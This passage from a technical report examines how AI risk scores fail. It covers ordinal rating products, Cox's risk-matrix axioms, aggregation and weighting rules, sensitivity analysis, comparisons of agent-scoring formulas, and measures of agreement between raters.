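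AI scores can fail in the same way. CORTEX multiplies ordinal ratings before it applies its curve, and Stelling and colleagues quote an AI developer's formula that multiplies frequency by two sums of other ratings. In radiotherapy, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) uses a product of three ratings, but concedes that statements such as "twice the risk" aren't formally valid and that averaging several people's ratings isn't justified either.

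### Why numerical bands don't solve the problem

An obvious remedy is to define each level by a range of numbers, as the UK government's toolkit does. This settles what a 3 means, but a product of the ratings can still put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose that probability and loss both run from 0 to 1, and that a scheme divides each into five equal bands:

| Risk | Probability | Loss | Ratings | Score | Expected loss |
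|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.39 | 0.59 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.230 |
| D | 0.41 | 0.41 | 3 and 3 | 9 | 0.168 |

D has the higher score, but C's expected loss is 37% larger. This is a rank reversal, where the smaller risk gets the higher score.

Relabelling the levels would not have exposed this error. D has the same impact rating as C and a higher likelihood rating, so it ranks above C whatever the labels. The error comes from the bands, which treat losses of 0.41 and 0.59 as equal but put probabilities of 0.39 and 0.41 a full level apart. If a ranking fails the relabelling test, the ratings don't support it, but a ranking that passes can still be wrong about the underlying quantities.

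Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, gives a version with three ratings. One biological agent scores 3, 3 and 6 on six-point scales, and another scores 4, 4 and 4. If 3 and 4 both count as medium and 6 counts as high, the first agent looks worse. But if the factors multiply, the products are 54 and 64, so the second agent is worse. (Rozell prints the first product as 36, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) Rozell adds that every qualitative ranking that preserves order, however elaborate, is subject to this inconsistency.

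The errors can be much larger than 37%. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example based on a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top frequency rating, but each one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so the first machine is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

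### What a consistent risk matrix must look like

A risk matrix is a table that gives each combination of likelihood and impact a priority, usually a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed when these colours can agree with an underlying quantity of risk. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out the argument, which takes risk to be probability times impact, with both measured from 0 to 1. Cox asks a matrix to satisfy three axioms:

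- Weak consistency: every risk in the top category (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom category (green).
- Betweenness: if likelihood and impact rise together, a risk can't go from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
- Consistent colouring: equal risks get equal colours, as far as a grid allows. Lines of equal risk are curves and cells are rectangles, so Cox enforces this only for red and green.

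These conditions rule out many familiar designs. Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Risks C and D show why, because they lie just either side of the edge between two cells and the one in the lower-rated cell is larger. Every shared edge has pairs like this, since a line of equal risk always slopes down across it.

Red is also impossible in the lowest row or column. Every cell there contains risks close to zero, because a tiny probability multiplied by any loss is tiny, and some of those risks are smaller than some green ones. Adding the other two axioms gives Cox's theorem: the whole of the lowest row and column must be green, and the second-lowest row and column can't contain red. A four-by-four matrix with three colours then has only one possible design:

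| Likelihood | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 | Impact 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

A three-by-three matrix also has one design, with a single red cell in the corner. A two-by-two matrix can't satisfy the axioms at all.

Published matrices often break these rules. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reported that most of the oil-industry papers in one review had inconsistently coloured matrices, with some red cells less risky than yellow ones.

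The bottom-right cell of the table is hard to accept because it makes the worst outcome green whenever its likelihood is in the lowest band, even if that outcome would bankrupt the retailer. Two of Cox's assumptions produce this result. One is that only expected loss matters. Wall rejects this, arguing that a measure of risk must also include how strongly the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome.

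The other assumption is that the lowest band starts at zero. Suppose instead that five bands each cover a factor of ten, from 0.00001 up to 1. The cell with the lowest likelihood and highest impact then has an expected loss of at least 0.000001, which is a hundred times the maximum for the cell where both are lowest. Weak consistency would allow the first cell to be red and the second green, but red and green cells still could not share an edge.

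### How many risks a matrix can tell apart

Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The share depends on the matrix and on how the hazards are spread over it. In a simple two-by-two matrix, high–high is a high risk, low–low is a low risk and the other two cells are medium. If probability and impact are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, 12.5% of pairs consist of a high and a low risk, the only combination that guarantees the right order. For the four-by-four design above, the share is 22%.

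A matrix can rank two risks correctly even when the ranking isn't guaranteed. Under the same assumptions, a medium risk in the two-by-two matrix is larger than a low one about 83% of the time, and a high risk is larger than a medium one 98% of the time. If a coin toss settles the ties, the matrix orders about 76% of all pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Cox's figure counts only the pairs whose ranking is guaranteed, so a manager who reads it as a success rate will underestimate how often the matrix is right.

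The assumption of independence matters more. Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and impact have a negative correlation, meaning that the worse events are the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the construction, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75 and each scale splits at 0.5, the same two-by-two matrix gives these results:

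| Severity | Frequency | Matrix category | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.75 to 0.50 | Medium | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.25 | Low | 0.125 to 0.141 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0 | Medium | 0.125 to 0 |

Every risk rated "low" is at least as large as every risk rated "medium". If severities are spread evenly, the matrix ranks only 28% of pairs correctly, even when ties are broken at random.

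Real hazards rarely follow an exact straight line, but many roughly fit the pattern. The refund agent would probably make many small mistakes and few ruinous ones, particularly if the retailer has put its strongest safeguards on large payments.

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Their frequency estimates came from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996. The rank correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81, so the data met the condition for Cox's result. The matrix still ordered the infections sensibly. Epstein-Barr virus, in the medium category, had a calculated risk of 90, while no infection in the low category exceeded 3.

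Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only by inventing four hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium, with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, although the same curve gave a risk of 10 for a virus rated low. A reversal is therefore possible for hazards of this kind, but the researchers didn't observe one. Their benchmark also relied partly on judgement. They had no direct measurement of severity, so they placed each disease in a category and gave the categories values from 10 to 100,000.

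The data did show range compression, with calculated risks in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. An aviation example from Wolters Kluwer shows how the wording of a scale can cause this. The International Civil Aviation Organization's severity table has no separate category for an accident that kills one or two people, so such an accident has to go in the same category as one with mass casualties.

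### How people read risk matrices

Even a consistent matrix won't help if its readers misunderstand it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with members of the British public. The experiments used likelihood bands from the UK's National Risk Register, where each band covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below.

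In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two hypothetical flood risks in one of four forms: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions comparing risks, such as which of two risks a flood defence had reduced more. People who saw the standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the paragraph averaged 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only those who saw the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than those who read the paragraph, and they averaged just 7.75.

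The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times the one before. People averaged 7.6 correct answers with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the larger ones. Part of this gain came from questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer by reading the larger labels. But the advantage remained when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

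The two sets of labels carry the same information, so many readers must have taken 1 to 5 as equal steps despite the instructions. A manager who sees the refund agent's 3 next to another system's 4 could easily make the same mistake. However, the participants were mostly not professional risk managers, and the experiments tested comprehension of a made-up flood problem, not whether better labels lead to better decisions at work.

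Colours can also influence decisions. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, cites other studies in which people preferred safeguards that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people showed this bias most. The centre recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

### When adding levels is defensible

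Adding ratings can be justified if the bands grow by a constant factor, but not on an ordinary ordinal scale. Suppose each level, on both scales, covers values ten times as large as the level below. A rating then approximates the logarithm of the quantity. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding the likelihood and impact ratings approximates the logarithm of the expected loss. A total that is one higher means a loss roughly ten times as large, whereas the product of the ratings has no such interpretation.

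This also explains the doubling labels for risks A and B. Multiplying the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 ranks risks in the same order as adding the levels 1 to 5, so both methods put A first. If each level stands for double the one below, A is probably the larger risk, and the usual products, 5 for A and 6 for B, are misleading.

The totals are still approximate, because with tenfold bands the expected losses within one cell can differ by a factor of up to 100. The totals can therefore rank two risks in the wrong order if they differ by one, but not if they differ by two or more.

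The growth factor also has to be the same at every step and on both scales. The bands behind the refund agent's score of 12 fail this condition, because a likelihood of 3 spans a factor of 2.5 (20% to 50%) and an impact of 4 spans a factor of 5 (£200,000 to £1 million). The National Risk Register's likelihood bands rise about fivefold at each step, but Sutherland and colleagues describe its impact scale as ordinal. Adding its likelihood and impact levels would need an argument that each step in impact is also about fivefold.

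Carmakers add ranks in this way under ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics. They add the ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, three scales that Krisper describes as logarithmic, and the total determines how strict the development process must be. Krisper objects that the boundaries between levels can be unclear. One exposure level covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that occur once a month or more for an average driver, so it isn't clear where six times a year belongs. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from the strictest class to the next one down halves the development effort, which gives a company a reason to prefer the lower rating.

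Vatanpour and colleagues make a more modest case for matrices. They think that building one can prompt a useful discussion of what might go wrong, and they recommend using the results to inform decisions but not to drive them. This is reasonable for triage, which picks out the risks that need attention first. Triage needs weak consistency, which guarantees that no risk in green is larger than any risk in red. The defence works only for matrices with this property, and it doesn't extend to ranking risks within a colour or dividing a budget among them.

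A matrix can also summarise estimates that people can check, unlike a pair of bare ratings. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a framework for public hazard warnings that starts from probabilistic forecasts of severity or impact and includes a consistent way to evaluate the warnings afterwards.

### AI Harmonics and statistics based on order

Another response is to accept that ratings are ordinal and use statistics that depend only on order. The median category and rank correlations stay the same if the categories are renumbered in the same order. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI incidents, to rank kinds of harm without assuming how much worse one level of severity is than another.

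Vei and colleagues use 816 expert annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The annotations record which of nine groups each incident affected and which of nine categories of harm it involved. The researchers then ranked the groups by severity, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to government (8) and the general public (9). They call this order illustrative and let users replace it. An incident's severity rank depends on who was harmed, regardless of how badly.

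For each category of harm, their metric (AIH) is the area under a curve that plots the severity ranks against the cumulative share of annotations. Working through the formula gives a simpler expression, where *M* is the number of groups:

AIH = (average rank − ½) ÷ *M*

Political and economic harms came first with 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical and psychological harms followed with 0.73. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harms (0.51) came last.

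Vei and colleagues say that only the order of the groups matters, but their formula replaces any severity numbers a user supplies with the ranks 1 to 9 and averages them, which treats the steps between groups as equal. Suppose one category of harm affects only workers, and another affects artists half the time and government half the time. The average ranks are 5 and 4.5, so the first category comes out as worse. With labels that double at each step (1, 2, 4 and so on), the averages are 16 and 64.5 and the second comes out as worse, so AIH fails the relabelling test that motivated it.

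The curves that Vei and colleagues plot allow a comparison that is valid for ordinal ratings. If one category's curve is never below another's, that category has at least as large a share of its harms at or above every severity level. Its average will then be at least as high whatever numbers are assigned to the severity levels, as long as they keep the order. Where two curves cross, the ranking of the averages depends on the spacing between severity levels, which ordinal data don't specify.

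The metric's close agreement with the Criticality Index, an existing measure for ordinal data on cyber risk, is weaker evidence than it looks. Vei and colleagues treat the agreement as confirmation, but they also prove that each measure is a linear function of the other, so the two would agree on any data.

Their other checks are more informative. The ranking of harms barely changed when they randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order up to five times, with rank correlations of 0.97 or higher. The highest and lowest categories also kept their places when they deleted 80% of the annotations at random. But swapping neighbours is a mild test. When they allowed any order of the groups, the value for political and economic harms ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Reversing the original order changes each value to one minus that value, which would move these harms from first place to last.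 Their high position therefore depends heavily on the decision to rank government and the general public at the top.

AIH also leaves out how often each kind of harm occurs, because it uses only the shares within a category. A category with ten incidents can outrank one with a thousand. AIH describes who bears a harm when it happens, so a retailer couldn't use it in place of a likelihood rating.

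### A procedure for testing a scale

Someone who has to decide whether to trust a composite score can test its scales in five steps, before looking at any incident data:

1. Check the anchors, the descriptions that define each level. Two reviewers should be able to apply them separately, which is difficult if a level says only "high". Reviewers of AI safety tests used a similar check in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), and it exposed severity categories that had no justification and ratings that relied on hidden value judgements.

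2. Check the units. Each scale should measure one kind of thing, or state how it converts between several. Krisper criticises a widely used engineering method for putting annoyances, failures of a product's functions and failures of safety on a single ten-level scale. For the refund agent, the retailer would have to say how many pounds lost are as bad as one customer wrongly refused.

3. Check the time period and what the likelihood applies to. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a complete definition: between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year on one site. The retailer's version might be the probability of at least one improper refund per agent per year, at a stated number of requests.

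4. Relabel the levels. The refund agent's ratings of 3 and 4 give 12, and a product-search tool with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 2 would score 10. Changing only the likelihood labels to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gives 16 for the agent and 32 for the tool. Unless the retailer can defend one set of labels, these ratings don't show which system to review first.

5. If the levels have numerical bands, calculate the smallest and largest expected loss for each combination of ratings. For the refund agent, the range is £40,000 to £500,000. If another system's range overlaps with this, either one could be the larger risk, and the manager needs estimates of the actual probabilities and losses to decide between them.

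## Checking how ratings are combined and weighted

Even if every rating is sound, the rule that combines them can produce a misleading score. To test the rule alone, assume that a point on any scale always stands for the same amount of harm, which rules out relabelling the levels. A reviewer rates two AI systems from 1 to 5 on physical injury, leaks of personal data, financial loss and unfair treatment. System A gets 5, 1, 1, 1 and system B gets 2, 2, 2, 2. Which one is riskier depends on the aggregation rule:

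| Rule | System A (5, 1, 1, 1) | System B (2, 2, 2, 2) | Riskier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 1.50 | 2 | B |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | A |
| Vote (number of harms on which the system rates higher) | 1 | 3 | B |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. The results differ because each rule reflects a different value judgement about compensation, meaning whether less of one harm can make up for more of another.

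The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, so one point less on one harm offsets one point more on another. A rates 3 points higher than B on injury and 1 point lower on each of the other three harms, so their means are equal. Slightly fewer leaks, losses and unfair decisions therefore make up for severe injuries in the score. This would be reasonable if all four harms were costs to the same budget, but they are not.

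The geometric mean responds to proportional changes, so raising a score from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising it from 2 to 4. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indices that rank countries, recommends it for limiting how much high scores can offset low ones. In its example, one country scores 21, 1, 1, 1 and another scores 6, 6, 6, 6. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14 because of its three low scores, while the second's is still 6.

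The geometric mean has the opposite effect in a risk score, where high ratings are bad rather than good as in that example. A's three 1s pull its score down and partly hide the 5. The score also creates the wrong incentives, because lowering A's injury rating from 5 to 4 cuts its score by 5%, while lowering one of B's ratings from 2 to 1 cuts B's by 16%. A developer could avoid this by rating safety instead, subtracting each rating from 6. A then has ratings of 1, 5, 5 and 5 and a geometric mean of 3.34, while B has a mean of 4. The ratings contain the same information as before, but the ranking is reversed and A correctly appears less safe.

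The maximum allows no compensation, so it can't distinguish A from a system rated 5, 5, 5, 5. Voting, which the OECD handbook also covers, uses only the order of the ratings, so relabelling the levels without changing their order doesn't affect the result. But B would be judged riskier than A by three harms to one, however terrible a 5 was. Voting can also produce a cycle. If three systems are rated (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three harms, the first is worse than the second on two harms, the second is worse than the third on two, and the third is worse than the first on two.

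### When a weighted sum makes sense

Most composite scores use a weighted sum, such as the arithmetic mean, which is the simplest case. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, says that a weighted sum is valid only under mutual preferential independence, which means that the trade-off between any two ratings doesn't depend on the level of a third.

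The refund agent from the earlier sections shows how this condition can fail. The retailer might rate it on the likelihood of an improper refund, the size of the loss and the inconvenience to customers. The retailer should accept very little extra inconvenience to lower the likelihood by one level if the loss is £50, but a lot if the loss is £500,000, so no fixed weights for likelihood and inconvenience can represent both trade-offs.

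The guide considers it a warning sign when people asked to compare two criteria reply "it depends". It suggests redefining the criteria before trying a more complicated formula. The retailer, for example, could combine likelihood and loss into an expected loss, then weigh that against inconvenience.

A sum also fails when harms or weaknesses amplify each other. The OECD handbook cites experiments in which several air pollutants together damaged plants far more than the sum of their separate effects. Similarly, an agent can leak private records directly only if it can both read them and send messages, but a sum adds no extra points for having both abilities.

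### Why likelihood belongs in a product

Likelihood is the clearest case in which independence fails, because the importance of a change in probability depends on what is at stake. Suppose that probability and loss both run from 0 to 1:

| Event | Probability | Loss | Average of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Even chance of a medium loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
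| Certain event that does no harm | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The average is the same for all three events, although only one of them has any expected loss. Cutting a probability by 0.1 also lowers the average by the same amount whether the loss is trivial or ruinous.

Adding levels works when they are logarithmic, as the previous section explained, which is why ship safety assessors add frequency and severity levels. The severity levels in *Formal Safety Assessment of a Fishing Vessel* are equivalent to 0.01, 0.1 and 1 deaths, each ten times the one before.

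Adding other terms to a product can bring the problem back, so a vulnerability with zero likelihood still gets 0.438 under *CORTEX*'s additive formula. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a similar fault in scores for banks' AI agents. Suppose a bank multiplies impact (1 to 10) by autonomy (1 to 5) and adds points for each tool. A document indexer with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1 and 60 read-only tools at 0.5 points each gets 2 + 30 = 32. Applying this formula to all 17 of the paper's example agents gives the indexer the eighth-highest score, above an agent that raises alerts when limits are breached.

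Narayanan and Nagaraj solve this by capping the tool points at 20 and adding 0.6 of the product to 0.4 of the tool points. The indexer's score falls to 9.2, in the lowest of three tiers. However, forty read-only tools reach the cap, and so do four tools that can make irreversible transfers, so the two agents get the same tool score.

### Weights are exchange rates

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how much one rating must change to offset a change in the other. *CORTEX* gives context a weight of 0.15 and technical surface a weight of 0.10, so a rise of 0.10 in the context rating cancels a fall of 0.15 in the technical surface rating. People usually choose weights by asking which quality matters most, but the answer doesn't determine how much of one quality should offset a change in another.

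Suppose the retailer scores its agents from 0 to 100 on both money lost, where 100 means £1 million, and customers wrongly refused, where 100 means 10,000 customers. With equal weights, one wrongful refusal counts the same as losing £100. If someone extends the money scale to £2 million and leaves the weights alone, one wrongful refusal counts the same as losing £200, although nobody has decided that refusals should count for twice as much.

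*Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK government's Green Book on appraising public spending, makes the same point using the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important to most buyers, but if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, it should have a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

The supplement recommends swing weighting, which asks people to compare the change from the best to the worst level on each scale. The retailer would ask whether it is worse to go from no losses to £1 million or from no wrongful refusals to 10,000. If the £1 million loss is worse, it gets 100 points, and if the 10,000 refusals are half as bad, they get 50. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, which make one wrongful refusal as bad as losing £50. A manager can dispute that figure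 much more easily than a bare weight of 0.33. The supplement says that "simple scoring and weighting", which skips this step, does not comply with the Green Book.

### Ratings that count the same thing twice

Weights also don't show how much each rating affects the final ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. All three ratings vary equally among the staff, but teaching and administration are correlated with each other (0.7) and not with publications. Despite the equal weights, teaching and administration each account for 66% of the variation in the total, while publications account for only 23%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because they overlap.

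Differences in spread have a similar effect. If the three ratings are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six real indices, including two university league tables. The stated weights often differed greatly from the actual influence, and in most cases no set of weights could have produced the influence the developers intended.

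AI risk scores can have the same problem. AIVSS adds ten equally weighted factor ratings, including autonomy, access to powerful tools and self-modification. If more capable agents tend to rate highly on all three, these three factors together will influence the ranking more than their share of the points suggests.

However, two ratings can be correlated without counting the same harm twice. The Green Book supplement advises against dropping correlated criteria unless one clearly affects the other. For the refund agent, "money lost" and "number of improper refunds" largely measure the same harm, but "customers wrongly refused" measures a different one and should count separately, even if the same error-prone agents cause both harms.

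### Minimum tiers and vetoes

A minimum tier rule uses the average to set the tier unless one rating is severe. If any 5 puts a system in the High tier, A is High and B stays in the tier set by its average of 2. VITAL's rule for agents that affect patients works this way. A veto goes further and rejects the option. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing options that miss any of them before calculating scores.

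Such a rule would matter for the bank score. An agent with the highest impact and autonomy is always in the top tier, because 0.6 × 50 = 30 and the tier starts at 28.5. But an agent with an impact of 9 whose every action needs a person's approval can't score more than 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, so it is always in the lowest tier, which ends at 15.2, whatever tools it has. This is reasonable only if the people approving its actions check them carefully. A bank that doubts they do could put every agent with an impact of 9 or more in at least the middle tier.

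The disadvantage of these rules is that a single rating can decide the outcome. If a second reviewer rates A 4 for injury instead of 5, the override no longer applies. A's average is then 1.75, so A drops from High to a tier no higher than B's.

The outcome can also depend on the conditions a reviewer assumes. Baweja (2026), in *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, graded simulated navigation and timing systems by their weakest sub-score. High scores are good here, so this corresponds to taking the maximum in a risk score. The same design reached Level 3 when an attacker jammed its signals but Level 0 under normal conditions, because it could not demonstrate recovery without an attack. Changing the weights would not have revealed this, since a rule based on the weakest sub-score has no weights.

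### Sensitivity analysis

Several rules and sets of weights are usually defensible, so a developer should find out how much the choice matters. The OECD handbook, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote, sets out a procedure:

1. List the choices that could reasonably have been different, including which ratings to use, how to scale them, the weights and the aggregation rule.
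2. Give each alternative a probability.
3. Draw one combination at random, recalculate every score, record the ranks, and repeat this many times.
4. Report the range of ranks for each item and how much of the variation comes from each choice.

For a risk score, the developer should also record the tiers. If only the weights vary, the results for Systems A and B can be calculated exactly. Suppose the four weights sum to 1 and every combination is equally likely. A scores higher than B whenever the weight on injury exceeds 0.25, which is true of 42% of combinations. If the Medium tier starts at 2.5 and High at 3.5, A is Low in 76% of combinations, Medium in 19% and High in 5%. B is always Low. A manager who saw only the equal-weight results would see the same Low score for both systems.

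The handbook applies the full procedure to 23 countries ranked by the Technology Achievement Index. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The aggregation rule had the most influence. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean. About half of the variation in the average shift came from combinations of choices, which a developer who changes one choice at a time would miss. When the analysts used only the arithmetic mean, the rankings varied much less.

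Testing one weight at a time is still useful for finding the weights that need the most care. *CAPE* (2026), which presents a score for ranking software vulnerabilities, lowered and raised each weight by 50% in 30 test cases. The ranking mostly held, but two weights determined much of the order. Halving either one pushed more than a third of the cases below the paper's threshold for a stable ranking.

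Some indices barely change when their categories are weighted or combined differently. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) rates countries' preparedness for the possibility of sentient AI. Weighting its categories equally produced a rank correlation of 0.995 with the original and moved one country to a different tier. Switching to the geometric mean moved countries by about one place on average and by five at most.

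When rankings do change, the middle tends to change most. This happened in the Technology Achievement Index and in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026). Baweja found the same pattern with 2,000 random sets of weights in each of five scenarios. When the systems were under attack, the most diverse design lost first place in only about 1% of draws. Under normal conditions it had a close competitor, and the winner changed in 22% of draws. Pooling the scenarios gives a change of winner in about 5% of draws, which hides the one scenario where the choice of weights matters. Baweja therefore recommends publishing the sub-scores and a range of ranks instead of a single number. If a boundary between AI risk tiers runs through the middle of the ranking, it falls where the order is least certain.

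### Two formulas for the same agents

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, compared two scoring formulas on 13 open-source AI agents. AgentRiskBOM is an inventory of what an agent can access, remember and do, modelled on the "bills of materials" that list a program's components. Its main formula uses six inputs: autonomy, the riskiest tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, persistent memory and weak governance. The second formula uses penalties and different weights.

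The two rankings of the 13 agents had a correlation of 0.73. If there were no ties, an agent's two positions typically differed by almost three places. The formulas gave the same five-level risk label to only six of the 13 agents (46%).

Even that agreement may be little better than chance. The main formula rated one agent High and none Low or Critical, so the other twelve shared the two middle labels. If the second formula had assigned labels at random, using each as often as the main formula did, the two would still agree on at least 43% of the agents on average.

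Rankings can agree much better than labels because a rank correlation doesn't depend on where the tier boundaries are. A formula that subtracted 10 points from every score would have a perfect rank correlation with the original, but every agent less than 10 points above a boundary would drop to a lower tier.

If a retailer requires human approval for every agent above a certain label, the choice of formula might determine which agents pay refunds unsupervised. It would be safer to calculate the label under several defensible formulas and have a person assess any agent whose label differs between them. Dutta and Moharir recommend the score for triage and for detecting changes in an agent, but not for automated certification, and say the label boundaries need calibration with human reviewers.

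They also take the correlation of 0.73 as evidence that the main score is more than an artifact of one formula. That is fair, but both formulas score the same agents using declared facts. If a developer lists an agent's credentials as narrower than they are, both scores can be too low even if they agree perfectly.

### Why a stable score can still be wrong

The OECD handbook says robustness is "certainly not" enough to guarantee a sensible index. Sensitivity analysis varies what a developer does with the ratings but doesn't check them against anything outside the score. In Baweja's study, a basic receiver scored 0.69 because its maker declared all seven protective techniques, while a better-equipped system scored 0.34. The basic receiver failed to limit its errors in all four attack scenarios, which only a test of its behaviour could show.

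A stable ranking can be a sign of a poor score. If a reviewer forms one general impression of each agent and rates that agent the same on all four harms, the agents will keep the same order under every set of weights and every rule in the first table. The score would pass a sensitivity analysis even though the four ratings reflect only one opinion about each agent.

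## Checking whether different raters give the same score

Sensitivity analysis takes the ratings as given, but a second reviewer might rate the same risk differently. If that reviewer rated likelihood one level lower, the refund agent's score would drop from 12 to below 10, the retailer's threshold for human approval. An agreement study estimates how often a different reviewer would change the outcome in this way.

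### How to run an agreement study

The retailer could write up about 40 cases, each describing an agent, its access, its safeguards and the event to rate. All the raters get the same text, so any differences in their ratings can't come from one of them having more information. The cases should span the scale, with several near the threshold, where a disagreement changes what the retailer does. The raters should be the people who would rate risks in practice, and each should work alone, without seeing the others' ratings. If they talk first, they will probably agree more, but the retailer won't learn how much the written instructions leave open to interpretation.

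A few months later, the same people should rate some of the cases again, mixed with new ones so the old ones are harder to recognise. If a reviewer's own ratings change over time as much as ratings differ between reviewers, choosing a different reviewer won't help.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently sort 50 agents into tiers:

| | B: Low | B: Medium | B: High | Total |
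|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Low | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| A: Medium | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| A: High | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on the diagonal, 36 of 50 or 72%. Some of that would happen by luck. If B had handed out the same labels at random, both reviewers would choose Low for 50% × 40% = 20% of agents, Medium for 12% and High for 4%, a total of 36%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers got from chance towards perfect agreement:

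kappa = (0.72 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.36) = 0.56

Plain kappa counts a disagreement between Low and High the same as one between Low and Medium. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements larger penalties. With quadratic weights, the penalty is 1 for a gap of one tier and 4 for a gap of two. The reviewers' penalties add up to 17, and random labelling would give 59 on average, so weighted kappa is 1 − 17 ÷ 59 = 0.71. If the penalty for a two-tier gap is only 2, weighted kappa is 0.63. Plain kappa for the same table is 0.56, so a developer who reports a kappa has to say which kind it is.

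Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works with more than two raters, missing ratings and different types of scale.

Percentage agreement can be misleading when one tier is rare. Suppose two reviewers each rate 5 of 100 agents High and the other 95 Low, but only one agent gets a High from both. They agree on 92% of the agents, but kappa is only 0.16 because they hardly agree on which agents are High.

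Correlation can't replace these measures. If A rates the likelihood for four agents as 1, 2, 3 and 4 and B rates them as 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the reviewers never agree. If the impact is 4 for every agent, A's scores are 4, 8, 12 and 16 and B's are 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the second agent needs human approval only if B reviews it.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can detect this gap. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases:

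ICC = variation between cases ÷ (variation between cases + variation between raters + leftover variation)

For these four agents, the ICC is 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.50 + 0) = 0.77. Another version, for "consistency", leaves out the variation between raters and gives 1. Even 0.77 is high for two raters who never agree, because a gap of one level is small compared with the spread of the agents. The ICC also treats the steps between levels as equal, so it is best to report it alongside the percentage of cases that both raters place in the same tier.

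### How consistently security analysts use CVSS

CVSS is a useful precedent for AI scores because its categories have had written definitions, a user guide and worked examples for years. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 active users with an average of 6.5 years' CVSS experience. Each person used version 3.1 to score four of eight security weaknesses from short written descriptions.

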